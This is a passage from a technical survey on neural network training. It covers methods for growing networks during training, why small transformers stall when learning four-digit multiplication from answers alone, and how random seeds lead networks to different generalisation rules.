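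TINY, the method of Verbockhaven and colleagues, first calculates how much of the desired change the existing weights can produce, then chooses new neurons to produce the rest. In the sine example, it would subtract the 40 per cent that the line can already provide. GradMax doesn't subtract this part, so it may add neurons that duplicate existing ones. TINY applies the calculation to one layer at a time, using the desired changes in that layer's inputs, which ordinary training computes anyway. A singular value decomposition ranks the possible neurons, and adding neuron k reduces the layer's squared bottleneck by λₖ², where λₖ is its singular value.

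TINY treats a small new neuron as a linear function of its inputs, so it can miss useful neurons. In the |x| example, the inputs are −1 and 1 and both desired changes are 2, so the inputs and desired changes are uncorrelated. Without a bias term, TINY would find nothing to add, although v·ReLU(x) solves the problem. Verbockhaven and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure and suggest adding random neurons, or neurons found by gradient descent, when it happens.

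They also prove that adding a single well-chosen ReLU neuron can always lower the training loss in a regression task with one hidden layer, even if the existing weights stay fixed. The guaranteed improvement is tiny. Each neuron multiplies the loss by at most 1 − g/(n³d), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of outputs, and g depends on how the data are arranged. With 1,000 examples, one output and g = 1, it would take about 700 million neurons to guarantee that the loss halves. If the existing weights are trained too, adding n neurons is enough to reach zero training error, but that proof assumes a polynomial activation function of degree n² or more.

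CAGE-NAS, by Florido Gomez and Rivaud (2026), in *CAGE-NAS*, uses the bottleneck to decide when to grow. Let r be the functional gradient and g the approximation to it that the current network can produce. The architecture stays fixed as long as

‖g − r‖ / ‖g‖ < ½.

If g is the closest point in the tangent space, the network grows unless the tangent space contains at least 80 per cent of the desired change, measured by squared length. In the sine example the figure is 40 per cent, so the network would grow even though gradient descent could still lower its loss. Splitting steepest descent would add neurons only once gradient descent could no longer do so.

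| Method | When it adds neurons | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade-correlation | When the error stops falling | Correlation with the remaining error |
| Splitting steepest descent | When parameter updates stop helping | Immediate fall in loss from splitting |
| Firefly | On a chosen schedule, often at a local optimum | Immediate fall in loss from splits, new neurons or new layers |
| GradMax | On a fixed schedule | Size of the gradient on the new weights |
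| TINY | On a fixed schedule in its main tests | Part of the desired change that existing weights cannot deliver |
| CAGE-NAS | When too little of the desired change is within reach | Share of the desired change within reach |

### Measured results

Evci and colleagues tested GradMax on students that started with half as many hidden neurons as their teacher and grew to the same size. Growing a student took 75 per cent of the computation needed to train a full-sized one from the start. With a 50-neuron teacher, the grown student reached the same training loss as the full-sized one. With a 10-neuron teacher, it did better than a student grown with random neurons but worse than the full-sized student. Evci and colleagues cite earlier studies that also found training the final network from scratch works better than growing one.

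Verbockhaven and colleagues compared TINY with their own implementation of GradMax on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Both methods started with a thinned version of ResNet18, a standard image network, and grew it to full size. The ranges below show test accuracy after further training, across two growth schedules.

| Width at the start | TINY | GradMax | Starting network trained without growth |
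|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 70.3–70.9% | 67.0–69.0% | 68.6% |
| 1/64 | 68.7–69.5% | 57.0–58.4% | 63.4% |

A ResNet18 trained at full size from the start reached 72.8 per cent, better than any grown network. When GradMax grew the thinnest version, the result was less accurate than if the network had never grown, even with up to 500 extra passes through the data. Adding neurons can therefore lower the final accuracy if the method chooses them badly. In a separate test, Verbockhaven and colleagues added neurons without any gradient descent. TINY's neurons raised accuracy to more than 17 per cent, while random ones left it at about 1 per cent, the same as guessing.

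Florido Gomez and Rivaud worked at a much smaller scale, with a synthetic regression task and a limit of 600 parameters. CAGE-NAS started with three hidden layers of two neurons each. They compared its final networks with 76,646 other architectures within the limit. For all four random seeds, the grown network had a lower test error than at least 99.8 per cent of the alternatives. When they retrained the same four architectures from scratch, the average error was 0.0700, compared with 0.0613 for the grown versions. The grown version had the lower error for three of the four seeds. Starting small and growing may therefore have led to better parameters as well as a good architecture, but four seeds on one task are too few to be sure.

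New neurons may not become useful even if adding them leaves the network's output unchanged. In *Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning*, de Lambilly and Duffner (2026) trained image networks that alternately grow and remove unneeded weights. When new neurons started with zero-weight connections to the existing ones, pruning removed all of them, because they added to the penalty on size before they had learned anything useful. Starting with random weights prevented this but disturbed the trained part of the network. The final networks were small and accurate, reaching 99.44 per cent accuracy on the MNIST digits with about 6,200 parameters.

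### Adding layers to language models

Developers of language models have enlarged networks during training mostly to save computation. *InfiX-V1*, a developer's report on a model with 209 billion parameters, argues that a network of fixed size is too large early in training and too small later. The model is a mixture of experts that uses 14 billion of its parameters for each token, and it grew in four steps during pretraining.

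To add depth, *InfiX-V1* (2026) stacks two overlapping copies of the network. For example, a model with layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 might become one with layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. This changes the output, unlike splitting a neuron, and involves no search for the most useful addition. In controlled experiments, the developers grew models of several sizes once each and compared them with models trained at the final size from the start. Both groups used the same data and learning-rate schedule. With training computation C, measured in petaflop/s-days, the fitted losses were

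2.426 × C^(−0.0597) from scratch and 2.394 × C^(−0.0597) with growth.

Growing a network lowers the loss by only 1.3 per cent compared with training from scratch using the same computation. But loss falls so slowly with computation that training from scratch would need about 25 per cent more to reach the same loss. These figures include the computation spent before the growth step.

The report also compares growth in depth and width, starting from the same saved copy of a 16-billion-parameter model. With equal computation, adding layers raised the average score on 11 benchmarks by 4.8 points, while adding experts and activating more of them for each token raised it by 0.7 points. These gains are relative to a model that stayed at its original size, so they don't show that growing a model is better than starting with a large one. The developers made new experts by copying the busiest existing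 ones and adding a little noise so that the copies could diverge. Adding more experts led to a larger eventual gain, but the gain took longer to appear.

*Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) also cites speedups of 1.4 to 2 times in earlier experiments on GPT-2, but warns that preserving a network's function as it grows doesn't guarantee fast learning afterwards. Singh, Band and Adeli (2025), in *Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling for Language Model Pretraining*, added layers while moving the training text from easy to difficult material. At 100 million and 1.2 billion parameters, their models did better on question answering and other tests. Because they changed the layers and the text together, these results don't establish how much the extra layers contributed.

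The loss of these language models was still falling before they grew, so none of them was stuck, and growth reduced the compute needed for further progress. Depth may also matter for a reason unrelated to compute, since some methods that work on longer inputs need a minimum number of layers, which extra width can't replace.

### Starting large instead

The usual alternative is to choose a large network at the start and never change its size. If it has more parameters than there are outputs to fit on the training set, it may be able to make any small change to those outputs, which would remove the bottleneck. For example, CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images with 100 outputs each, or 5 million outputs in total, and ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters. The teacher-student experiments showed that extra neurons also make traps less common. A wide network that starts with small weights also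 behaves like a narrow one that gains neurons during training, so it doesn't need a separate algorithm to add them.

Language models cannot remove the bottleneck this way. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens has 200 predictions to adjust for every parameter, so a large part of the desired change may always be impossible.

A large network takes more computation to train and run, but growing a network also requires extra computation. Douka, Verbockhaven and colleagues (2025), in *Growth strategies for arbitrary DAG neural architectures*, extended TINY to add layers and connections as well as neurons. Their more energy-efficient search strategy used 70 per cent more energy than training the right architecture from the start would have, had it been known. They estimated that finding it by trying 35 architectures would have taken about four times as much energy as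 growing it. CAGE-NAS needs the full matrix J, which has a row for each training output and a column for each parameter. That is manageable for 600 parameters, but for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 the matrix would have about 55 trillion entries.

Adding neurons also does not ensure that a better fit will generalise. When Douka and colleagues grew a network on MNIST, each addition let training accuracy rise again after it had levelled off. They interpret this as an escape from possible local minima. But the network increasingly overfitted the data between additions, and its test accuracy rose slowly. After 20 additions, it correctly classified 99.7 per cent of the training examples and 96.2 per cent of the test examples.

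Sometimes the bottleneck keeps a network from fitting noise. Suppose the points (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 3) come from y = x + 1 plus noise. The line fitted to them has a training loss of 0.5. Adding the neuron v·ReLU(x) removes the bottleneck, and training then reaches zero loss with the function 3·ReLU(x), but the population loss rises from 0.85 to 1.29.

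## A transformer that stays stuck: four-digit multiplication

A small transformer can learn to multiply two four-digit numbers perfectly without outputting intermediate steps. If the same transformer trains only on problems and their answers, it stops improving when about 1 per cent of its answers are right. Researchers who compared the two results concluded that the failing network was stuck in a local optimum.

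### Why the middle digits are hardest

Long multiplication adds up columns of one-digit products. If we number the digits of a and b from the right, starting with a₀ and b₀ for the units, column k contains every product aᵢbⱼ for which i + j = k. Call the sum of these products sₖ. Adding the carry from the previous column gives a running total tₖ, which determines both the answer digit cₖ and the next carry rₖ:

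tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁, cₖ = tₖ mod 10, rₖ = tₖ/10 rounded down.

For 473 × 628, the calculation goes as follows.

| Column | Sum of products | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3×8 = 24 | 0 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 3×2 + 7×8 = 62 | 2 | 64 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 3×6 + 7×2 + 4×8 = 64 | 6 | 70 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 7×6 + 4×2 = 50 | 7 | 57 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 4×6 = 24 | 5 | 29 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | none | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

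The answer is 297,044. Its units digit depends on only two input digits. The leading digits depend on all six, but a rough estimate is often enough to get them right. For example, 470 × 630 = 296,100 has the correct first two digits. A middle digit depends on several products and an exact carry, and an error of one in the total makes the digit wrong.

In a four-digit problem, columns 0 to 6 contain 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 products, and c₇ is the last carry. The digit c₃ depends on all eight input digits, and the carry out of its column can reach 35.

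Knowing only part of a middle column is of little use. Without the carry, whether the sum of column 3 is odd or even depends on four products. If all digits are equally likely, each product is even three times out of four. Someone who knows none of the products and guesses that the sum is even will be right 53 per cent of the time. Knowing one product raises this to 56 per cent, two to 63, three to 75 and all four to 100. An unknown carry, which is odd about as often as even, would pull all these figures close to 50. The task therefore resembles sparse parity, where a nearly correct set of inputs is no better than a wrong one.

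Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, measured the accuracy of each digit of the product in a one-layer transformer trained to multiply two five-digit numbers. It always got the units digit right, and it got the leading digit right 91 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 40 per cent on the second digit from the left, 33 per cent on the tens digit, and 9 to 14 per cent on the six digits in between, which is little or no better than guessing. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that the outer digits are also learned first when a five-digit number is multiplied by a single digit. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, found the same for numbers of up to 40 digits.

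### Training on answers alone

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads on 80,800 four-digit problems and their answers. It learned the answer digits c₀, c₁ and c₇ almost immediately and c₂ after a delay, but it never learned c₃ to c₆. After 13 passes through the data it got about 1 per cent of answers right, and it was no better after 60. Accuracy was just as low on the training problems, so the network had not memorised them.

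About 81 per cent of individual digits were right, which exact-match scoring does not show. If c₀, c₁, c₂ and c₇ were always right, the other four must have been right about 62 per cent of the time on average, so the network had evidently learned something about them before it stalled.

A transformer with 12 layers and eight heads also got about 1 per cent of answers and 80 per cent of digits right, and its loss stalled on the same middle digits.

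Other experiments suggest that size can matter. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, on 808,000 problems, ten times as many as Bai and colleagues used. Trained directly on the answers, it got 29 per cent of four-digit products right and 1 per cent of five-digit ones. The paper also lists results for MathGLM, a family of models trained for arithmetic. Without written-out steps, versions with 100 million, 500 million and 2 billion parameters got 80, 90 and 95 per cent of four-digit products right. The finding that size makes no difference therefore applies to one comparison, between models with 2 and 12 layers trained from scratch on a fairly small dataset.

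### Written-out steps that gradually disappear

Bai and colleagues then trained the small transformer on the same problems with a chain of thought, a series of written-out steps between the problem and the answer. For 12 × 34, the steps include 48 (12 × 4) and 360 (12 × 30). After each pass through the data, Bai and colleagues removed eight tokens from the start of the chain, using a method that Deng and colleagues had developed. By the end, the network saw only the problem, as in direct training, and it got all 1,000 test problems right.

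The failed and successful networks have the same architecture and end training on the same task. The successful network reaches almost zero loss, so the architecture doesn't need more neurons. The failed network could still have an expressivity bottleneck at the point where it stopped, because a bottleneck depends on how a small parameter step from that point can change the network's output.

Deng and colleagues also used the method to teach GPT-2 Small to multiply nine-digit numbers with 99 per cent accuracy. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) had earlier trained one network to predict the internal states of another that writes out its steps. Their method, described in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on five-digit products from 2 to 96 per cent.

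Bai and colleagues also worked out part of what the successful network does. Each attention head in its first layer combines one digit of a with one digit of b and stores information about their product at a position in the sequence. The second layer collects the stored products that a particular answer digit needs. A linear formula could recover the running total tₖ from the successful network's internal state with much smaller errors than from the failed network's. When the researchers changed one input digit at a time, the middle digits of the failed network's answer did not respond to all the inputs that should affect them.

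Writing out steps helps only if each step is simple enough. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained a small transformer to write out the partial products and then sum as many as nine of them in a single step. The model got the products right but not the sum. Twenty times as much training raised its score on multiplication from 0 to 8 per cent, or 2 of 25 test problems.

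Several of these papers mention commercial models that could not multiply, but those remarks are now dated. Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 got only 6 of 100 four-digit products right. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test updated on 15 June 2026, gave newer models seven multiplication problems, five times each. The largest problem multiplied two nine-digit numbers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. No model had solved the largest problem in May 2025, but its answer key contained a rounding error at the time, so the test may have marked correct answers wrong.

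Some recent results are less good. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter and Jerzak, April 2026) reported that models could read numbers from text, images and audio with over 99 per cent accuracy and still fail to multiply them exactly. Success in such tests is also weak evidence about the problem that Bai and colleagues studied, because a model can avoid that problem by writing out its steps or using a calculator.

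### What the answers alone do not teach

Bai and colleagues found a way to train the small transformer without any written-out steps. They attached a linear formula to each of two attention heads in the second layer, and trained these formulas to predict the running total at every digit of the answer. The loss became

L = L(answer) + λ × average of (predicted tₖ − tₖ)²,

where λ sets the weight of the extra term. With this loss, the network got 99 per cent of four-digit products right. It again learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ first, but then moved on to the middle digits and learned c₅ last.

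The extra term helps because partial progress lowers it. The loss on an answer digit depends only on the last digit of tₖ, which the network can hardly predict from one product when the column contains several. The squared error depends on the size of tₖ, so knowing one of the four products in column 3 removes a quarter of the error, leaving the carry aside. Even a weighted sum of the eight input digits, which multiplies none of them together, can remove 83 per cent. The gradient can therefore direct the attention heads towards the digits they need from the start of training.

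A missing training signal for one digit can also prevent a network from learning others. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits, with the answer written units first. When they left the thousands digit of the answer out of the loss, error on the other three digits stayed near 90 per cent, the rate for guessing, even though the units digit of a sum depends only on the units digits of the inputs. They suggest that the network first learns the strongest correlation in the data, here between the leading digits of the inputs and the leading digit of the sum, and that it can learn the lower digits only after it has begun to represent carries.

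*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about parity that shows how disappearing steps can supply the missing signal. As before, the target is the product of k inputs out of n, but here k grows in proportion to n. An earlier theorem shows that a network trained on the answers alone, with slightly inaccurate gradients, does hardly better than guessing if the numbers of examples and gradient steps grow only as a power of n.

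The written-out steps in this proof form a tree: they multiply the relevant inputs in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on up to the answer. Each stage of training hides another level of the tree, while another layer of the network learns to compute it. For k relevant inputs, the proof needs only log₂k stages. In an experiment with 16 relevant inputs out of 30, about 145 million sets of inputs were possible, but each of the first written-out steps required finding one pair out of 435. A four-layer network reached 100 per cent accuracy after four stages.

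The theorem covers a simplified transformer whose connections already follow the levels of the tree, although the network still has to learn which inputs belong in the tree. The theorem supports the idea that intermediate steps make the gradient informative, but it does not cover multiplication or a standard transformer.

### Changing the format or the architecture

In October 2026, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau reported in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* that a six-layer transformer could learn four-digit multiplication directly from the answers if the digits were separated by spaces. The best of three runs got 89 per cent of the answers right, and the other two got 80 and 78 per cent. Without the spaces, accuracy was 1 per cent, but they tried that format in only one run.

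With spaces, the network learned the digits from the outside in, starting with c₀ and c₇, then c₁ and c₆, then c₂ and c₅, and finally c₃ and c₄. Most of its remaining errors were off-by-one errors in the middle digits, as a slightly wrong carry would produce. In the run without spaces, the middle digits had still not converged after 200,000 steps, twice the length of the runs with spaces.

A transformer predicts each token from the position before it. Without spaces between the answer digits, the position that holds one digit also has to prepare the next. Satariyan and colleagues found that the network used the spaces to prepare the next digit. For one middle digit, they copied the internal state at the preceding space from one problem into another with a different carry. In up to 84 per cent of cases, the answer digit changed to match the carry from the first problem.

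They did not test why the spaces help. The spaces may help by giving each prediction a separate position, but they also give the network more positions to compute with and may make the columns easier to line up.

Qiu and colleagues combined several changes to teach transformers five-digit multiplication. Their one-layer network scored zero, and adding layers alone raised this only to 1.6 per cent. Adding easy examples, in which the second number had at most one non-zero digit, raised the deeper network's score to 64.9 per cent. When they also reversed the answers, so that the units came first, it reached 99.9 per cent. Neither easy examples nor reversed answers helped the one-layer network, so success in these experiments required both more layers and changes to the training data. The runs lasted only 2,000 steps, so some of the networks that failed may have been learning slowly.

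*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, March 2026) replaces the transformer with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same rule and respond only to their immediate neighbours. The grid starts with the products of the two numbers' binary digits. At each step, the products move diagonally towards one column, where they add up, and the carries move along that column one cell at a time.

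A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It got every test problem right, including products of 4,096-bit numbers. Transformers trained on the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when Wei applied that step repeatedly to larger grids.

Wei concludes that multiplication doesn't inherently require a network to connect distant digits, and that this requirement comes from how a transformer receives and processes the numbers. The experiment supports this, but the automaton had a much easier task than the transformer in Bai and colleagues' study. Its grid already contained every one-digit product, its training data included the correct result of each step, and it got more steps for longer numbers.

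Size did affect how reliably the automaton learned. With 81 parameters, only 3 of 10 runs produced a rule that worked on longer numbers, compared with 9 of 10 with 161 parameters and all 10 with 321. The two-layer student networks showed a similar pattern.

Making a transformer larger does not reliably help it learn four-digit multiplication from problems and answers alone. Going from 2 to 12 layers made no difference when the format and the loss stayed the same. Networks with six layers or fewer scored 78 to 100 per cent when training used an extra loss term, spaces between digits, or intermediate steps that were later removed.

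### Local minimum or long plateau?

Bai and colleagues' main evidence for a "local optimum" is that the loss on the middle digits stopped falling and did not start falling again within 60 passes through the data. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes the model as stuck "no matter how long it trains". No finite run can establish that, and grokking shows that improvement can come very late in training.

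The gradients also do not show whether the model is at a minimum, at a saddle or on a very gentle slope. Bai and colleagues measured them separately for each answer digit and found that the middle digits still produced gradients after their losses had levelled off. This does not rule out a minimum, where the gradient of the total loss over the whole training set must be zero, because the gradients for single digits can cancel each other out and gradients from small batches are noisy.

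Several findings make a long plateau plausible. The small transformer learned c₂ after a delay, and c₃ needs one more product and a larger carry, so the delay before learning it could be far longer. Parity, which is difficult for a similar reason, also produces long plateaus. Direct training also succeeded, at least partly, with GPT-2 Small, with MathGLM and with spaces between the digits. But those experiments changed the network or its data, and therefore the landscape, so we cannot infer from them what kind of point stopped the original network.

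The failed network could also be in a true local minimum. If it gets the middle digits right 62 per cent of the time, it must have some approximate method for them. To switch to the correct method, it might first have to give up part of the approximate one, which would raise the loss. The trapped six-neuron student faced the same kind of barrier. Nobody has shown that this happens in multiplication, and a very long plateau seems more likely.

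Researchers could decide between the two by examining the stalled network. They would lower the learning rate until the noise died down, then measure the size of the gradient over all the training problems. If it was clearly above zero, the network would still be on a slope. If it was close to zero, they could search for a direction in which the loss curves downward. This doesn't require computing the full Hessian, so it is practical for a network of this size. Finding such a direction would show that the network was near a saddle. If the lowest curvature was zero, the test would be inconclusive, as it was for the product of three small factors.

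Another test would be to add the running-total loss to the stalled network for a few steps and then remove it. If the network returned to its old loss after every such short trial, it would probably be in the basin of a minimum. If even a very short trial was enough to start lasting progress, a plateau or saddle would be more likely. A long trial would prove little, because it could carry the network over a barrier.

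Much longer runs from many random seeds would also help, especially if researchers regularly measured how accurately a linear formula could recover t₃ from the network's internal state. If that accuracy improved steadily while the loss stayed flat, it would be hidden progress of the kind found in parity.

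## Solutions that fit the training data equally well but generalise differently

The stalled multiplication network failed on its training problems as well as on new ones. Other networks fit their training data almost perfectly but fail on a new kind of input, because more than one rule fits the data and training found the wrong one. Retraining the same network with a different random seed, the number that sets its initial parameters and the order of its data, may produce the right rule.

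A model with two parameters can behave this way. Let its output be u³x₁ + v³x₂. In every training example, x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or both −1, and the correct answer is that same number. Any u and v for which u³ + v³ = 1 fit the data perfectly. Under gradient flow,

du/dt = 3u²(1 − u³ − v³), dv/dt = 3v²(1 − u³ − v³),

which keeps 1/u − 1/v constant. As with the units in simplified attention, a small head start becomes a large one. From u = 0.010 and v = 0.009, training ends with u close to 1 and v at about 0.083, so the model relies almost entirely on x₁. If the starting values are the other way round, it relies on x₂. Given the new input x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first model outputs almost 1 and the second almost 0.

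With random starting values between 0 and 0.01, about 99 per cent of runs give an output within 0.05 of either 0 or 1. The share falls to about 90 per cent with starting values of up to 0.1. The training loss reaches zero in every run and all the solutions lie on one connected curve, so results can split into two groups even when the loss landscape has a single valley.

### Adding numbers longer than those in training

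In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of 1 to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make the task learnable, they wrote the answers starting from the units digit and added markers that helped the networks match up the digits. For each network size, they trained 200 networks that differed only in their random seeds.

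At many network sizes, the exact-match scores formed a low cluster and a high cluster. As the networks got wider or deeper, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the average rose more smoothly. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got more than 20 per cent of the answers right. Both the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs rose gradually, except for a jump between two and three layers.

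Suppose, for illustration, that every successful run scores 90 per cent and every failed run scores 5 per cent.

| Network size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Medium | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Very large | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

A researcher who trained one network of each size would see a single clean jump 71 per cent of the time, and the jump could come at any of the three increases in size. In another 25 per cent of cases, the score would drop at least once as the networks grew.

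Scaling curves in the experiments varied in the same way. On a second task, counting from one number to another, networks with seed 93 improved suddenly as size increased, while those with seed 205 improved almost linearly. Reusing a seed at a different size doesn't produce related starting weights, so each point on these curves is a separate random draw.

Exact match can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous score. For each problem they took the highest loss on any token of the answer, then averaged this over the problems. They chose the highest loss because a failed network gets only a few tokens wrong, and averaging over the whole answer would obscure those errors. The runs still formed two clusters on this score.

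Networks with eight attention heads per layer first succeeded in some runs at three layers, and six-layer networks did so at two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues call the smallest size at which any run succeeds the minimum capacity for the task. It can be well below the size at which most runs succeed, so a developer who trains only one network per size may overestimate the size needed.

The exact minimum number of layers is uncertain. If all 200 runs at some size fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.5 per cent. The paper's appendix also lists two-layer networks among those with the most clearly split addition results, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum of three layers. The counting task gives clearer evidence that a minimum exists. One-layer networks of every width tested were nearly perfect at the training lengths, but all failed on sequences twice the longest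 training length.

Changes in the success rate can also make larger networks look worse. When Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer networks on the counting task, the average score fell before it rose again, but the average among successful runs rose throughout. The overall average dipped because the share of successful runs temporarily fell.

### Qwen2.5 with a new last layer

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues randomised the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, an existing open language model. They then trained it further on different mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For each mixture, they made 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version.

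When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10 per cent, some copies still scored near zero, while the rest scored at least 25 per cent, the score for guessing. Above 20 per cent, all the copies scored around 25 per cent or better. All copies of the version with 1.5 billion parameters reached this level with only 10 per cent exam questions, although some experiments on this version used 20 copies instead of 80. In the smaller model, the loss on the exam also split into clusters at 10 per cent, while the ordinary training loss formed a single cluster. According to a statistical test, the split in exam loss was very unlikely to be due to chance.

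A model that scores near zero on a multiple-choice exam usually isn't giving valid answers. The split is therefore mainly between copies that had relearned the answer format and copies that hadn't, so it is weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning. The copies also shared all their other pretrained weights, so they may not vary as models trained separately from scratch do.

### What the split means for the dispute over sudden abilities

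Those who believe in real thresholds can point to the two clusters, which remain under a continuous score, and to the abrupt appearance of successful runs at a minimum size. But if the chance of success rises gradually above that size, a jump in one developer's series of models doesn't show where the ability became possible, because it may only show where one of the developer's runs first happened to succeed.

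The sceptics are right that a smooth change can underlie a sudden jump. In these experiments, though, the smooth change is in the probability that a run succeeds, which a better scoring rule can't reveal from only one run at each model size. To predict how a larger model will do, a developer would have to estimate both the chance that a run succeeds and how well successful runs perform.

These experiments compare finished networks, so they don't show how quickly any of them learned to generalise. Some of the failures may also be temporary. Zhao and colleagues trained the addition networks until they converged on the training lengths, but in grokking, generalisation can come long after convergence.

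### Basins that correspond to different rules

Researchers had linked this kind of split to the landscape a few years earlier. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a new output layer and the order of the training data.

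To compare two copies, A and B, Juneja and colleagues mixed their parameters in varying proportions,

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B,

and measured the loss for values of α between 0 and 1. If the loss doesn't rise along this straight line, the networks are linearly connected, a form of what researchers call mode connectivity. The copies fell into two clusters, with high ridges between them and much lower ones within each.

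The 12 copies in the smaller cluster mostly ignored word order, so they would tend to conclude from "the judge thanked the lawyer" that the lawyer thanked the judge. Those in the larger cluster took some account of sentence structure.

| Cluster | Accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs | Accuracy on misleading pairs with the same words |
|---|---|---|
| 12 copies | 83.9% | 9.6% |
| 88 copies | 84.4% | 30.1% |

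Even the better cluster did poorly on the misleading pairs, but a test on ordinary sentences would hardly have distinguished the two.

A ridge of high loss on the straight line between two networks doesn't by itself mean that they follow different rules. With the loss (ab − 1)², the settings (2, ½) and (½, 2) give exactly the same function, yet the loss halfway between them is 0.32. They are also connected by the curve ab = 1, where the loss is zero throughout. Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths of low loss between their two clusters, and the networks along those paths tended to do badly on the misleading pairs. Juneja and colleagues define a basin as a region where the straight lines between networks cross no ridges. Under the broader definition, which groups connected minima together, both clusters may belong to one basin.

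The ridges still seem to affect training. In a similar experiment on recognising paraphrases, copies near the boundary tended to drift towards the better cluster, but those deep inside either cluster moved further in. More training would probably not have helped the copies deep in the worse cluster, but a better starting point might have. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear clusters and did better on the misleading pairs.

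### Grammar and brackets

Later studies trained small transformers from scratch on tasks with two known rules. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) trained them to turn statements into questions. To turn "the dog that can swim will bark" into a question, English moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, giving "will the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, giving "can the dog that swim will bark?" The training questions came only from sentences for which both rules give the same answer.

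All 50 runs on each set of training data reached 100 per cent accuracy on new sentences of the same kind. On sentences that distinguish between the rules, every run whose accuracy stabilised ended at either 0 or 100 per cent. Accuracy in the other runs kept fluctuating during training, and the results form two clean clusters only if those runs are excluded.

The training data strongly influenced which rule the networks learned. They were trained to copy statements as well as to form questions. When none of the copied statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, all 50 runs failed to learn the correct rule. When all of them had one, most runs learned it. The variety of sentence structures among the copied statements also mattered. With fewer than five structures, networks applied the correct rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50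 or more, nearly all runs settled on a general rule.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the task with 80 seeds and different network sizes, with 90 per cent of the copied statements favouring the correct rule. Three-layer networks clustered at about 70 per cent accuracy, while most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent and some scored zero. The larger networks were more consistent, including when they were wrong. When the researchers instead varied the share of statements favouring the correct rule, average accuracy jumped from near zero to 80 per cent once the share reached 10 per cent. An average over many seeds can therefore also change abruptly.

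In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 networks to recognise correctly nested brackets. Every incorrect string in the training data had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed just by counting. All the networks got at least 99 per cent of ordinary strings right. On strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers in the wrong order, most networks followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule. A small third group judged strings by the first symbol alone, although that rule would have failed on many of the ordinary strings.

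No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, while networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the seed and the training settings. Here too, a network needs a minimum capacity to succeed, but having that capacity doesn't guarantee success.

By looking at a network's attention heads on ordinary strings, Li and colleagues could usually predict which rule it followed. Networks with heads that tracked nesting errors tended to follow the nesting rule on the unusual strings. But when they disabled these heads, some turned out to have been making the networks less likely to follow that rule. A pattern inside a network can therefore help predict its behaviour without causing it.

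### A spread of outcomes

Runs can also differ without splitting into two groups. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then taught each network a new task, working out the angle between two lines joining cities. The training examples used either cities in the Americas or cities elsewhere, and the test combined the two.

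The networks' pretraining losses were all within 5 per cent of each other, but their best accuracy on the combined test ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Most did badly, with 216 networks in the lowest accuracy group and 47, 12 and 3 in the successively higher groups. Of the 27 networks with the lowest pretraining loss, only two were among the 15 most accurate.

The difference came from how the networks represented the cities internally. Yang and Park trained two poor networks to imitate the internal states of a good one, which raised their accuracy to 28 and 27 per cent. When the poor networks imitated the good one's outputs instead, their accuracy stayed at about 7 per cent.

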